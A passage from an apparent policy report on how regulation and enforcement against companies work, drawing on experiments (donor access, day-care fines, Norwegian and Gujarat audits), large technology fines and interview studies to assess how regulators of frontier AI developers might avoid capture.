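Restrictions on officials who leave for industry don't address the loyalties that officials bring from earlier jobs. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a study of SEC accountants who had worked for large audit firms. They were less likely to detect errors in a company's accounts if their old firm had audited the company, even though they had no financial stake in the outcome. The bias faded over several years, so a one-year or two-year restriction may be too short. deHaan and colleagues found no such difference among SEC lawyers who had come from private firms, but had far fewer cases to compare.

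An AI regulator could keep new staff away from their former employer's models until the bias has had time to fade. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the person who best understands a model may have recently helped to build it. She would have to leave its evaluation to colleagues who know it less well.

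## Experiments on donor access, fines and inspections

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign treatments at random, which largely rules out the alternative explanations that complicate studies of donations and job moves. The experiments described here tested congressional offices, parents, importers and factories, but no AI companies, and some of the results apply to AI much better than others.

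### Donors and meetings

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives, all from one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. None of them had yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. The group mentioned those donations to some offices and not to others, and *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the results.

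The legislators' offices were sorted into 64 small sets of similar offices, and one office was drawn at random from each set. Those 64 offices received an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other 127 received the same email with "local constituents" in place of that phrase.

| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents | Described as donors | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
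|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it often got them one with someone more senior. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only three of the 127 "constituent" offices and five of the 64 "donor" offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress.

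The experiment doesn't show why offices reacted this way. They may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the bill. The email didn't say that anyone had given to the legislator, so the offices were not repaying a known favor. Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as large for people who hand checks directly to legislators.

Donor access may work differently in local government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But public bodies must by law answer such requests, while members of Congress can decline any meeting.

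Nine legislators cosponsored the chemical bill during the experiment, the same share in both groups, but that is too few to tell whether better meetings increased support for it. A large AI developer could probably get a meeting with a chief of staff without donating anything. The result matters more for a small startup or a safety nonprofit with no donors among its members, because it is more likely to have to explain its amendment to a junior aide.

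### A small fine for late parents

The best-known experiment on small fines took place at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late parents for four weeks (*A Fine is a Price*, 1998 draft, published in 2000). Six of the centers then began charging 10 shekels per child when a parent arrived more than ten minutes late, and the other four served as a comparison. Over the next twelve weeks, lateness at the six centers nearly doubled. It stayed high even after the centers dropped the fine, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary.

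The usual explanation, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) put it, is that the fine turned extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting now felt that they were paying for her time. Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on guilt, is that parents hadn't known what a center would do if they kept coming late, and learned from the fine that it would charge them 10 shekels. Either explanation could account for the lateness that continued after the fine ended.

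Ten centers is a small sample, and the details of the fine may have mattered a lot. According to the teaching website Living Economics, the fine was the same however late a parent was, and the centers added it to the monthly bill. In a French city that fined late parents at its municipal centers, lateness instead fell over the first year. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a family as a last resort. The city didn't randomize anything, so its experience can't show which of these features worked. The Haifa experiment tested only one small fine, so it isn't evidence that a large one would backfire.

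Every day, parents see the teacher they have inconvenienced. A company that only calculates profit has no guilt for a fine to displace, so the commodity explanation fits it badly. The explanation could still apply to the company's employees. An engineer who thinks of safety testing as a duty may argue for it less forcefully once her managers start describing skipping it as a $1 million expense.

The explanation based on learning applies more easily to companies, because even a purely calculating company has to guess how a government will react. It can take a low statutory maximum as some evidence of that, but not of what lawsuits or new legislation might cost. Nobody has shown that a small fine makes companies break a rule more often than no fine.

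### Likelihood and size of punishment

To test how the likelihood and size of punishment affect compliance, economists give volunteers money, let them gain more by breaking a rule, and vary the inspections and penalties. In most of these experiments, compliance rises with both. Lana Friesen compared the two directly in a 2012 experiment and found that a larger fine deterred more than an equivalent increase in the likelihood of punishment, contrary to the common belief that certainty matters more.

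Laboratory volunteers play for small sums and know the exact odds, whereas companies have to guess them. A regulator that wants to raise the odds also has to convince companies that it has done so, which seems to be difficult. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes an experiment in which Danish taxpayers received letters threatening a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. Reported income rose, but surprisingly little. In Minnesota, high-income taxpayers who received a letter about a higher risk of audit reported much less tax than those who received no letter.

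Telle ran an experiment with Norway's environmental agency. The agency had a list of about 2,000 companies that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia, and it had hardly ever checked them for hazardous substances. Between 2007 and 2010 it conducted 534 audits. Some of the audited companies, chosen at random, were visited by an official, and the rest filled in the same form themselves and mailed it back.

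Officials found violations at 54% of the companies they visited, while only 30% of the companies that audited themselves reported any. Because companies were assigned at random, the true rates should have been about the same in both groups, so self-audits missed nearly half of what visits would have found. Some companies may have misunderstood the rules rather than hidden violations, but the regulator is equally uninformed in either case.

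Audits improved later behavior. A year later, 26% of audited companies had a violation, compared with 41% of companies the agency hadn't audited the year before. Visits had a much larger effect than self-audits. Announcing more audits had no measurable effect. The agency sent some companies a letter saying it would check more importers. In later audits, it found violations at 41% of the companies that had been sent the letter and 33% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

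Telle's preferred explanation for why the letter had no effect is that the agency usually began with a warning and punished only companies that ignored it. A company could therefore do nothing until an official came, then fix the problem without being punished. An AI regulator that always started with a warning would give developers the same reason to wait. Telle's sample was small, and the agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to AI incident reports. But California and New York depend heavily on such reports, and developers probably won't report everything an inspector would have found.

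Roughly doubling inspections improved compliance only slightly in a trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The trial covered 960 factories, of which 481 received extra inspections, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. The regulator used recently retired staff to raise the number of inspections from about two a year to four, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research.

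Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did so little because they were assigned to factories at random. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that inspections cut pollution three times more when officials chose the factories than when the same number were assigned at random. Taking away officials' discretion to prevent favoritism, as some of the studies of political connections recommend, could therefore make inspections less effective.

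With only a handful of frontier developers to oversee, an AI regulator needs to choose which model, safeguard or incident to examine, rather than which companies to visit by lottery. The Gujarat officials were good at that kind of choice despite having poor information. For the EU's small evaluation unit, a reliable tip about one model could be more useful than several routine checks.

### Auditors that companies choose and pay

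As a cheaper alternative to visits, Telle suggests making companies hire a consultant or accountant to verify what they report. Gujarat had required something similar since 1996. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the results to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

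Almost everyone involved thought the reports were worthless. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

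- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

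Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. In back-checks at the same factories, 59% exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

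Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the drop. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, so factories slightly above a limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, under 10% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power. That share rose to over 70% for factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

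Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every factory in the new system got it at the same time. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to learn to collude. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and a very rough estimate put the benefits at $7,300. 3ie later reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

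### What an AI regulator could copy

When a frontier developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has the same conflict of interest that spoiled the Gujarat audits. There are so few developers that an evaluator can hardly afford to lose one as a client.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it works the same way with five companies as with 500. A regulator could pay evaluators a fixed fee from a levy on developers, like the one that funds New York's DIGIT. The fee would have to cover the cost of a thorough evaluation, since an underpaid evaluator has a reason to skip tests even if the developer has no influence over her.

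The regulator could also choose the evaluator, though a lottery makes sense only if several evaluators are competent. An evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated work of this kind. Longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friendly. The evaluator might still hope for a later job or consulting contract with the developer, and central payment does not prevent that.

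Back-checks would be easier than in Gujarat in one way, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model if the developer keeps a copy, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. Disagreements would be harder to interpret, because a test for dangerous capabilities depends on how skillfully the evaluator draws them out, and two honest teams could reach different conclusions. The second team should therefore repeat some of the original tests exactly, to catch false reporting, and run some of its own, to catch weak testing. With only ten evaluations a year, a 20% sample would be two, so the regulator might as well check all ten.

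The accuracy bonus needs many similar sites. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year and could average each one's errors over several pollutants and factories. With three AI evaluators, a single chance disagreement could decide who earned the bonus. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could also discourage them from trying unusual tests, which may be the ones that find something new.

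A better check for a small market is to give evaluators a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have a developer plant a hidden flaw in a copy of a model and then ask the evaluator to assess that copy. A few such tests could expose a careless evaluator, but they would be less likely to expose a corrupt one, who might guess which models were tests or find out from the developer.

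Large numbers also helped the researchers detect the problem in Gujarat, because hundreds of readings just below a limit are clear evidence of fabrication. One AI model narrowly passing a test would not be clear evidence of it. A regulator with five developers would also have too few to run a useful experiment on whether its reform had worked, so it would have to rely on the Gujarat result and on back-checks of individual reports.

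Gujarat's auditors also had legal limits to compare their readings with, and the regulator could shut down the worst offenders. California has neither, since AI developers write their own thresholds and face only small fines. Independent evaluators would still give the public and the courts better information, but the Gujarat factories that faced only mild penalties did not reduce their pollution.

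## What large fines have done to technology companies

Technology companies have faced some of the largest fines in history, but these have often changed little. In several cases the company's share price rose on the news.

### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data. Facebook settled, and an order that became final in August 2012 barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The order also required Facebook to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor check the program every two years.

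Four months later, according to the FTC (2019), Facebook stopped telling users on its main privacy page that apps used by their friends could collect their data, although the apps continued to do so. Facebook promised in April 2014 to stop this collection, but the FTC alleges that some developers kept their access until at least June 2018. Meanwhile, a personality quiz had harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

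The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after journalists exposed the firm. PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook's privacy program while the violations were going on. It was working for Facebook, just as Gujarat's old auditors worked for the companies they were supposed to check.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion privacy fine, almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere. The fine was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, and less than one quarter's profit. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook stock pops on earnings jump, but it takes $3B charge* (2019) reports that Facebook would have earned $5.43 billion in the first three months of 2019 if it had not set money aside for the fine. In the next quarter, Facebook took in $5 billion of revenue about every 27 days.

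In April, Facebook warned investors to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion. Its shares rose about 6%, adding roughly $40 billion to its value (Euronews, 2019), but it had announced strong earnings at the same time, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the fine. The reaction in July is better evidence. When news of the FTC's decision came out, the shares rose 1.81%, adding $10.4 billion to the company's value, according to TechSpot's *Facebook's $5 billion fine adds $10 billion to company's value*.

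Investors had been expecting the fine for months and had now learned that nothing worse was coming, so their reaction doesn't mean that the fine made Facebook richer. Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC* cites a Washington Post report that the FTC had first considered penalties in the tens of billions of dollars.

### The dissent and the new order

The FTC's commissioners approved the Facebook settlement by three votes to two. Chopra (2019), who voted against it, complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the majority had cited no estimate of what Facebook gained from breaking the 2012 order. He thought the gain was probably well above $5 billion. In a 2012 case, the FTC had obtained $22.5 million from Google for a violation that it thought had earned the company at most $4 million. A fine of five times the gain deters a profit-seeking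 company if the chance of punishment is above one in five. The same calculation is impossible for Facebook because nobody has published its gain.

The majority replied, reasonably, that a court might have awarded less. Chopra accepted that a trial was risky but thought it was risky for Facebook too.

The two sides also disagreed about the settlement's other terms, which last 20 years. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of every new product. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face civil and criminal penalties for certifying falsely. The FTC gained the power to remove the outside assessor, who now had to do independent testing instead of relying on what managers said. The FTC's chairman, Joe Simons, said these terms would change the company's "entire privacy culture".

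Chopra replied that the terms mostly required paperwork. Facebook could still decide how much data to collect, as long as it wrote down its reasons. He compared this to a regulator telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts rather than install them. He granted that a few terms, such as limits on the use of phone numbers, were real restrictions, but narrow ones. Much the same criticism applies to the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves in California and New York.

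A federal judge approved the FTC's settlement with Facebook in April 2020. He called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and "underhanded" and said he might have chosen different remedies, but felt bound to defer to the government, according to EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020).

Three years later the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to run the effective privacy program that both orders required (D.C. Circuit, 2024). The agency proposed to stop Meta from using minors' data to target advertising. It also wanted to block new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no weaknesses (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). Meta went to court, and in November 2026 it was still arguing that only the court, not the FTC, had authority over the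 settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The FTC's allegation is unproven, but the first settlement is hard to call a success when the agency itself says that the company didn't comply.

The deal also released Facebook's executives from liability, even though, as Chopra noted, the majority could not point to a single deposition of Zuckerberg. Shareholders later sued the directors, claiming that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg. They sought at least $7 billion and settled for $190 million, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Insurers will pay under the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Personal liability does little to deter executives if their company pays for their release and insurers cover the rest.

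### How New Mexico reached $25 billion

New Mexico brought its own case over Cambridge Analytica, and in October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53, but the jury had found more than 43 million violations.

The Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) explains how the penalty got so large. Jurors considered 34 questions about whether Facebook had misled people. The state argued that each deception had affected everyone in New Mexico, including people who didn't use Facebook, so on some counts the jury found 2.1 million violations. If a court had counted each of the 34 as a single violation, the maximum would have been $170,000.

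The violations would have allowed a total of about $220 billion, according to Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*, but the judge limited it by awarding roughly $580 for each one. Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion and plans to appeal, so the final figure could be far lower. Delay will be expensive this time, because interest runs at 15% a year, or $3.75 billion, which is probably more than Meta could earn by investing the money.

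The state's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion because they thought Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. The shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement. They had also risen about 1% in August, when Meta agreed to pay other states up to $18 billion over claims that it had designed its platforms to addict teenagers. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) attributes that rise to relief, since the states had said they would seek as much as $1.4 trillion and the deal left the advertising business alone. Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so even $25 billion is only about five months of its profit.

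### European fines

European regulators have fined technology companies more often than American regulators have. The table lists some of the largest and best-known decisions through 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission made the 2023 decision, and the European Commission made the rest.

| Company and subject | Year | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, rebates to computer makers | 2009 | €1.06 billion | Annulled in 2022; the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million in 2023 |
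| Google, shopping results | 2017 | €2.42 billion | Upheld in 2024 |
| Qualcomm, payments to Apple | 2018 | €997 million | Annulled in 2022 |
| Google, Android phones | 2018 | €4.34 billion | Cut to €4.125 billion in 2022; Google appealed again |
| Google, search advertising | 2019 | €1.49 billion | Annulled in 2024 |
| Meta, data transfers to the US | 2023 | €1.2 billion | Meta appealed |
| Apple, music apps | 2024 | €1.8 billion | Apple appealed |
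| Apple, app store rules | 2025 | €500 million | Apple appealed |
| Meta, consent to advertising | 2025 | €200 million | Meta appealed |
| Google, advertising technology | 2025 | €2.95 billion | Google said it would appeal |
| X, transparency rules for platforms | 2025 | €120 million | First fine under the Digital Services Act |

The five decisions from before 2020 have had the most time to go through the courts, which annulled three of them. Those three made up about a third of the €10.3 billion total. The judges mostly found that the Commission had not analyzed the effects on competition carefully enough, and in Qualcomm's case that it had also broken procedural rules. A company that expects a one-in-three chance of getting its money back will treat the fine as about a third smaller.

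The cases were also slow. The Commission opened its investigation of Google's shopping results in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. By then many of the comparison sites that had complained were much smaller or gone.

Whether a company has to pay a fine during its appeal depends on the law. A company that challenges a Commission competition fine must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Under Irish data protection law, a fine isn't due until a court confirms it. Ireland's regulator had imposed more than €3 billion in fines by the end of 2024 and had collected less than 1% of that.

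Changes in conduct have been modest. After the 2017 decision, Google let rival shopping services bid for space in its results. In March 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding under the Digital Markets Act, a newer law for the largest platforms, that Google was still favoring its own services in search. After the Android decision, Google offered European phone users a choice of search engines, but its share of searches stayed at around 90%. The Irish regulator ordered Meta to suspend data transfers to the US, but two months later the EU and the US agreed on a new legal basis for such transfers.

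Penalties that grow until a company obeys seem to have worked better. In 2022 the Dutch competition authority fined Apple €5 million a week for failing to let dating apps use other payment systems. Apple let the fines reach their €50 million ceiling and changed its terms enough to satisfy the authority a few months later. In June 2025 Apple revised its European app store rules just before the European Commission could start fining it daily. Meta agreed in December 2025 to give European users a new choice about personalized advertising, also under threat of recurring penalties. Three cases can't prove that the penalties caused these changes, since the companies were also appealing and negotiating.

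An older case, against Microsoft, is the closest parallel to the AI laws. Microsoft had made a binding promise to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, but for 14 months it failed to show the choice to about 15 million of them. During that time it wrongly stated in a compliance report that it was keeping the promise. The Commission fined it €561 million in 2013, about 1% of its annual revenue. Microsoft called the failure a technical error. A regulator that relies on an AI developer's own reports could miss a broken safety commitment in the same way.

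### Trade threats from the United States

Most of these fines fell on American companies, and some of those companies have asked their government for help. In January 2025 Zuckerberg compared European fines to a tariff and said the US government should defend its technology industry. The next month President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September, he threatened a trade investigation. In December 2025 his trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. The State Department then barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the rules for platforms.

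Such threats can work. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. The evidence for an effect on European enforcement is weaker. Reuters reported that the Commission had postponed the Google decision because its trade commissioner feared for a tariff deal on cars, but the delay lasted only a few days. The 2025 fines on Apple and Meta were each about 0.15% of annual revenue, though the law allows up to 10%. Political caution could explain fines this low, but so could the law being new and the short period the violations covered.

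It is hard to tell whether this is capture, because the companies' requests and the threats are public, but nobody outside the Commission knows what it would have done without them. Trade pressure could also discourage officials from opening a case at all, and such cases would not appear in a list of fines.

### Fines that other companies notice

A fine may have most of its effect on companies that didn't receive it. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward tested this in "Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance" (2005), a study of water pollution by US pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward think the mills were learning how tough their regulator was. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no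 detectable effect.

These were ordinary pollution fines, far below a billion dollars, but a mill can often avoid a violation cheaply by running its treatment equipment more carefully. The mills also had numerical limits and reported their discharges regularly, so a plant manager could tell how likely regulators were to notice a violation.

For AI, this suggests that a regulator's first case will matter to every developer, not just the one that pays. But a first fine far below what the developer gained by breaking the rule would teach the others that violations are profitable. Shimshack and Ward's study was observational, so its results may partly reflect states becoming stricter in other ways when they started fining mills.

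### When the victims are not customers

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a scandal damages a company's reputation. They compare the company's share price on the day of the news with the price they would predict from the rest of the market. They then reduce the loss in value by the fines and damages that investors could expect. If a company loses $500 million in value and expects to pay $100 million, they estimate the damage to its reputation at $400 million, meaning business that it will lose or have to conduct on worse terms.

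In "The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books" (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin measured the losses of 585 US companies that regulators had accused of falsifying their accounts. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out and about $3.08 more. Lost reputation explained $2.71 of the additional loss, about seven and a half times the 36 cents explained by legal penalties.

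Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found a very different result for pollution in "The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations" (2005), which examined 478 environmental violations. The companies' share prices fell only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost, with little or no sign of a further loss from damage to their reputations.

The likely reason is that the victims were different people. Investors and lenders who discover that a company lied to them will charge it more for capital or refuse to deal with it. A family living downstream of a paper mill may never have bought anything from the mill, so it can't take its business elsewhere. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) found the same pattern among British companies that financial regulators had punished. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had hurt customers or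 investors, and there were none when it had hurt third parties.

Facebook fits this pattern better than it first appears to. The privacy violations harmed its users, but its revenue came from advertisers, whom the violations did not harm. Chopra made a similar point when he called advertisers and developers the company's core constituency.

Some AI failures hurt paying customers. A hospital can switch to another supplier if a model leaks its patients' records, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent leaks. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 fall mostly on other people. A victim of a terrorist attack planned with a model's help, for example, was probably never the developer's customer. Skipping the assessment that might have prevented the attack could even please customers in the short run, because they would get the model sooner. The developer's expected losses beyond the fine would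 then come mostly from lawsuits.

Fear of reputational damage may deter AI developers somewhat more than this. A bank that reads about a skipped safety test may wonder what else the developer skipped, and researchers who care about safety may leave for a competitor. But these studies give little support for setting a low fine and relying on bad publicity to provide the rest of the deterrence.

### A bill that grew with the violation

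In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That June, a judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The settlement covered about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each.

The total was so large because US copyright law sets damages per work, which makes liability proportional to the number of books copied. Damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. At trial, Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion.

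Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about 30% of its annual revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion, while Facebook's 2019 penalty was 9% of its annual revenue. The two payments were almost the same share of company value, at 0.8% of the $183 billion valuation at which Anthropic had just raised money and 0.9% of Facebook's market value. A fast-growing AI company can therefore treat a payment that is very large relative to its revenue as a tolerable cost of having moved quickly.

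Still, $3,000 is perhaps a hundred times the price of a book, so buying the books would have been far cheaper. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had trained. If having the books early helped Anthropic reach that valuation, the company could have gained more than it paid.

The authors could also sue as a group of copyright owners, without a public official acting for them, and each work increased the amount they could claim. SB 53's penalties have neither feature. Deciding what to count would also be harder for safety rules than for copyright, because the number of books roughly tracks the number of people wronged, while a skipped assessment may hurt nobody or thousands.

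## Interviews and document studies of industry influence on AI policy

A company that wants to avoid large penalties can try to influence a law before anyone writes it. Voting records and enforcement data don't show this kind of influence. Researchers have therefore interviewed people who follow AI policy and studied documents written by companies, public commenters and journalists. These studies describe in useful detail how companies try to influence AI policy, but reveal much less about how often the companies succeed.

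### What policy experts said in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They found these experts through published lists, web searches and personal referrals, and looked for a range of political views. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. This excluded people with an obvious reason to play down industry influence, but also those who knew best what the companies were asking for.

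Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which ones mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Direct contact, such as private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, often through funding | 10 |
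| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers deferring to people with prestige or a technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |

These counts don't measure how strong each channel is, because an expert who had watched a company rewrite an amendment would count the same as one with only a general impression.

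Most of the experts did not think US AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. Few talked about enforcement, probably because the US, the UK and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. One who did recalled racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. This expert said officials had let technology companies break old rules for as long as ten years, and that every year without enforcement made its absence seem more normal.

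Several of these answers are out of date. California and the European Commission now have rules to enforce, so interviewers could ask experts about real regulators. One expert had argued that AI companies weren't trying to keep rivals out because their products weren't yet commercially successful, but that argument fits poorly now that AI companies have billions of dollars in revenue. Experts would probably also rank donations higher, since AI companies and investors have begun funding super PACs.

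### Setting the agenda

The argument interviewees described most vividly was that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China. Lobbyists regularly made this argument to policymakers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety oversight because it will then dominate AI. Abiri thinks this belief is badly mistaken. But policymakers have their own reasons to worry about China, so an official who repeats the argument may not have learned it from a lobbyist.

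*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Leach looked for widely shared beliefs that rest on the industry's view of the public interest or on older ideas about technological progress. The study has the same difficulty, because a transcript can show that a senator and a chief executive share such a belief, but not which of them held it first.

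Companies can also set the agenda by choosing how technical the debate is. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Legislators need technical detail to write a workable rule, but a debate about how to measure a model's capabilities may displace one about whether anyone should release the model, and groups without engineers may drop out.

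A third method is to offer a ready-made solution. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and other developers followed with similar safety frameworks. One interviewee said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. This proved a good prediction, as California and New York now require such frameworks. Legislators may have copied the idea because companies had made it look like the natural approach, or because it already existed and would be easy to adopt. It would be capture only if the public would otherwise have got something better. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, so the alternative might have been no law at all.

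Wei and colleagues suggest weakening this kind of influence by giving outside groups access before a draft exists, since the first draft determines much of what follows. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough.

Companies don't fully control the agenda, however. National security had been the lobbyists' best argument against regulation, but between June 2025 and May 2026 it became an argument for regulation. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about regulations imposed "under the guise of national security". By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration had assigned the renamed institute to review AI models, and the National Security Agency was using a new model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products.

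### Safety research as a reason to wait

AI companies use the language of safety to argue against binding rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) document this in company letters, blog posts and responses to government consultations.

Their main example is evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Companies' safety frameworks present these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but their letters to governments describe the same science as "nascent". Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had urged the US government in 2023 to help develop the tests. More research then makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific, while companies can still call the science too immature for a law. The AI Now Institute's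 *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar contrast in practice, with large parts of the industry fighting SB 1047 while OpenAI and Anthropic were signing voluntary testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The companies' two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a test can be good enough for a company that revises its methods every few months and still be unsuitable for a statute that might not change for ten years. This is a reason to oppose laws that prescribe particular tests, but not to oppose a duty to report accidents or protect whistleblowers. A company that also cites immature science against those duties is probably just opposed to regulation.

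Yew and Judge also describe technical choices that could make an existing law harder to enforce. In federated learning, each user's device does part of the training, so the company never collects the users' data in one place. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that privacy techniques of this kind would make it hard to show that it complied with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets, or to give officials direct access to the data. Such a design lowers the detection probability in the deterrence formula, even if the company chose it to protect privacy. The final act did not explicitly exempt these techniques. It did exempt many open-source systems, but others besides Google had requested this, so Google's request alone doesn't explain the exemption.

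Yew and Judge don't argue that the safety techniques fail, and they don't test whether any official was persuaded. They chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, so the paper can't show how common that pattern is.

### Who supplies evidence to regulators

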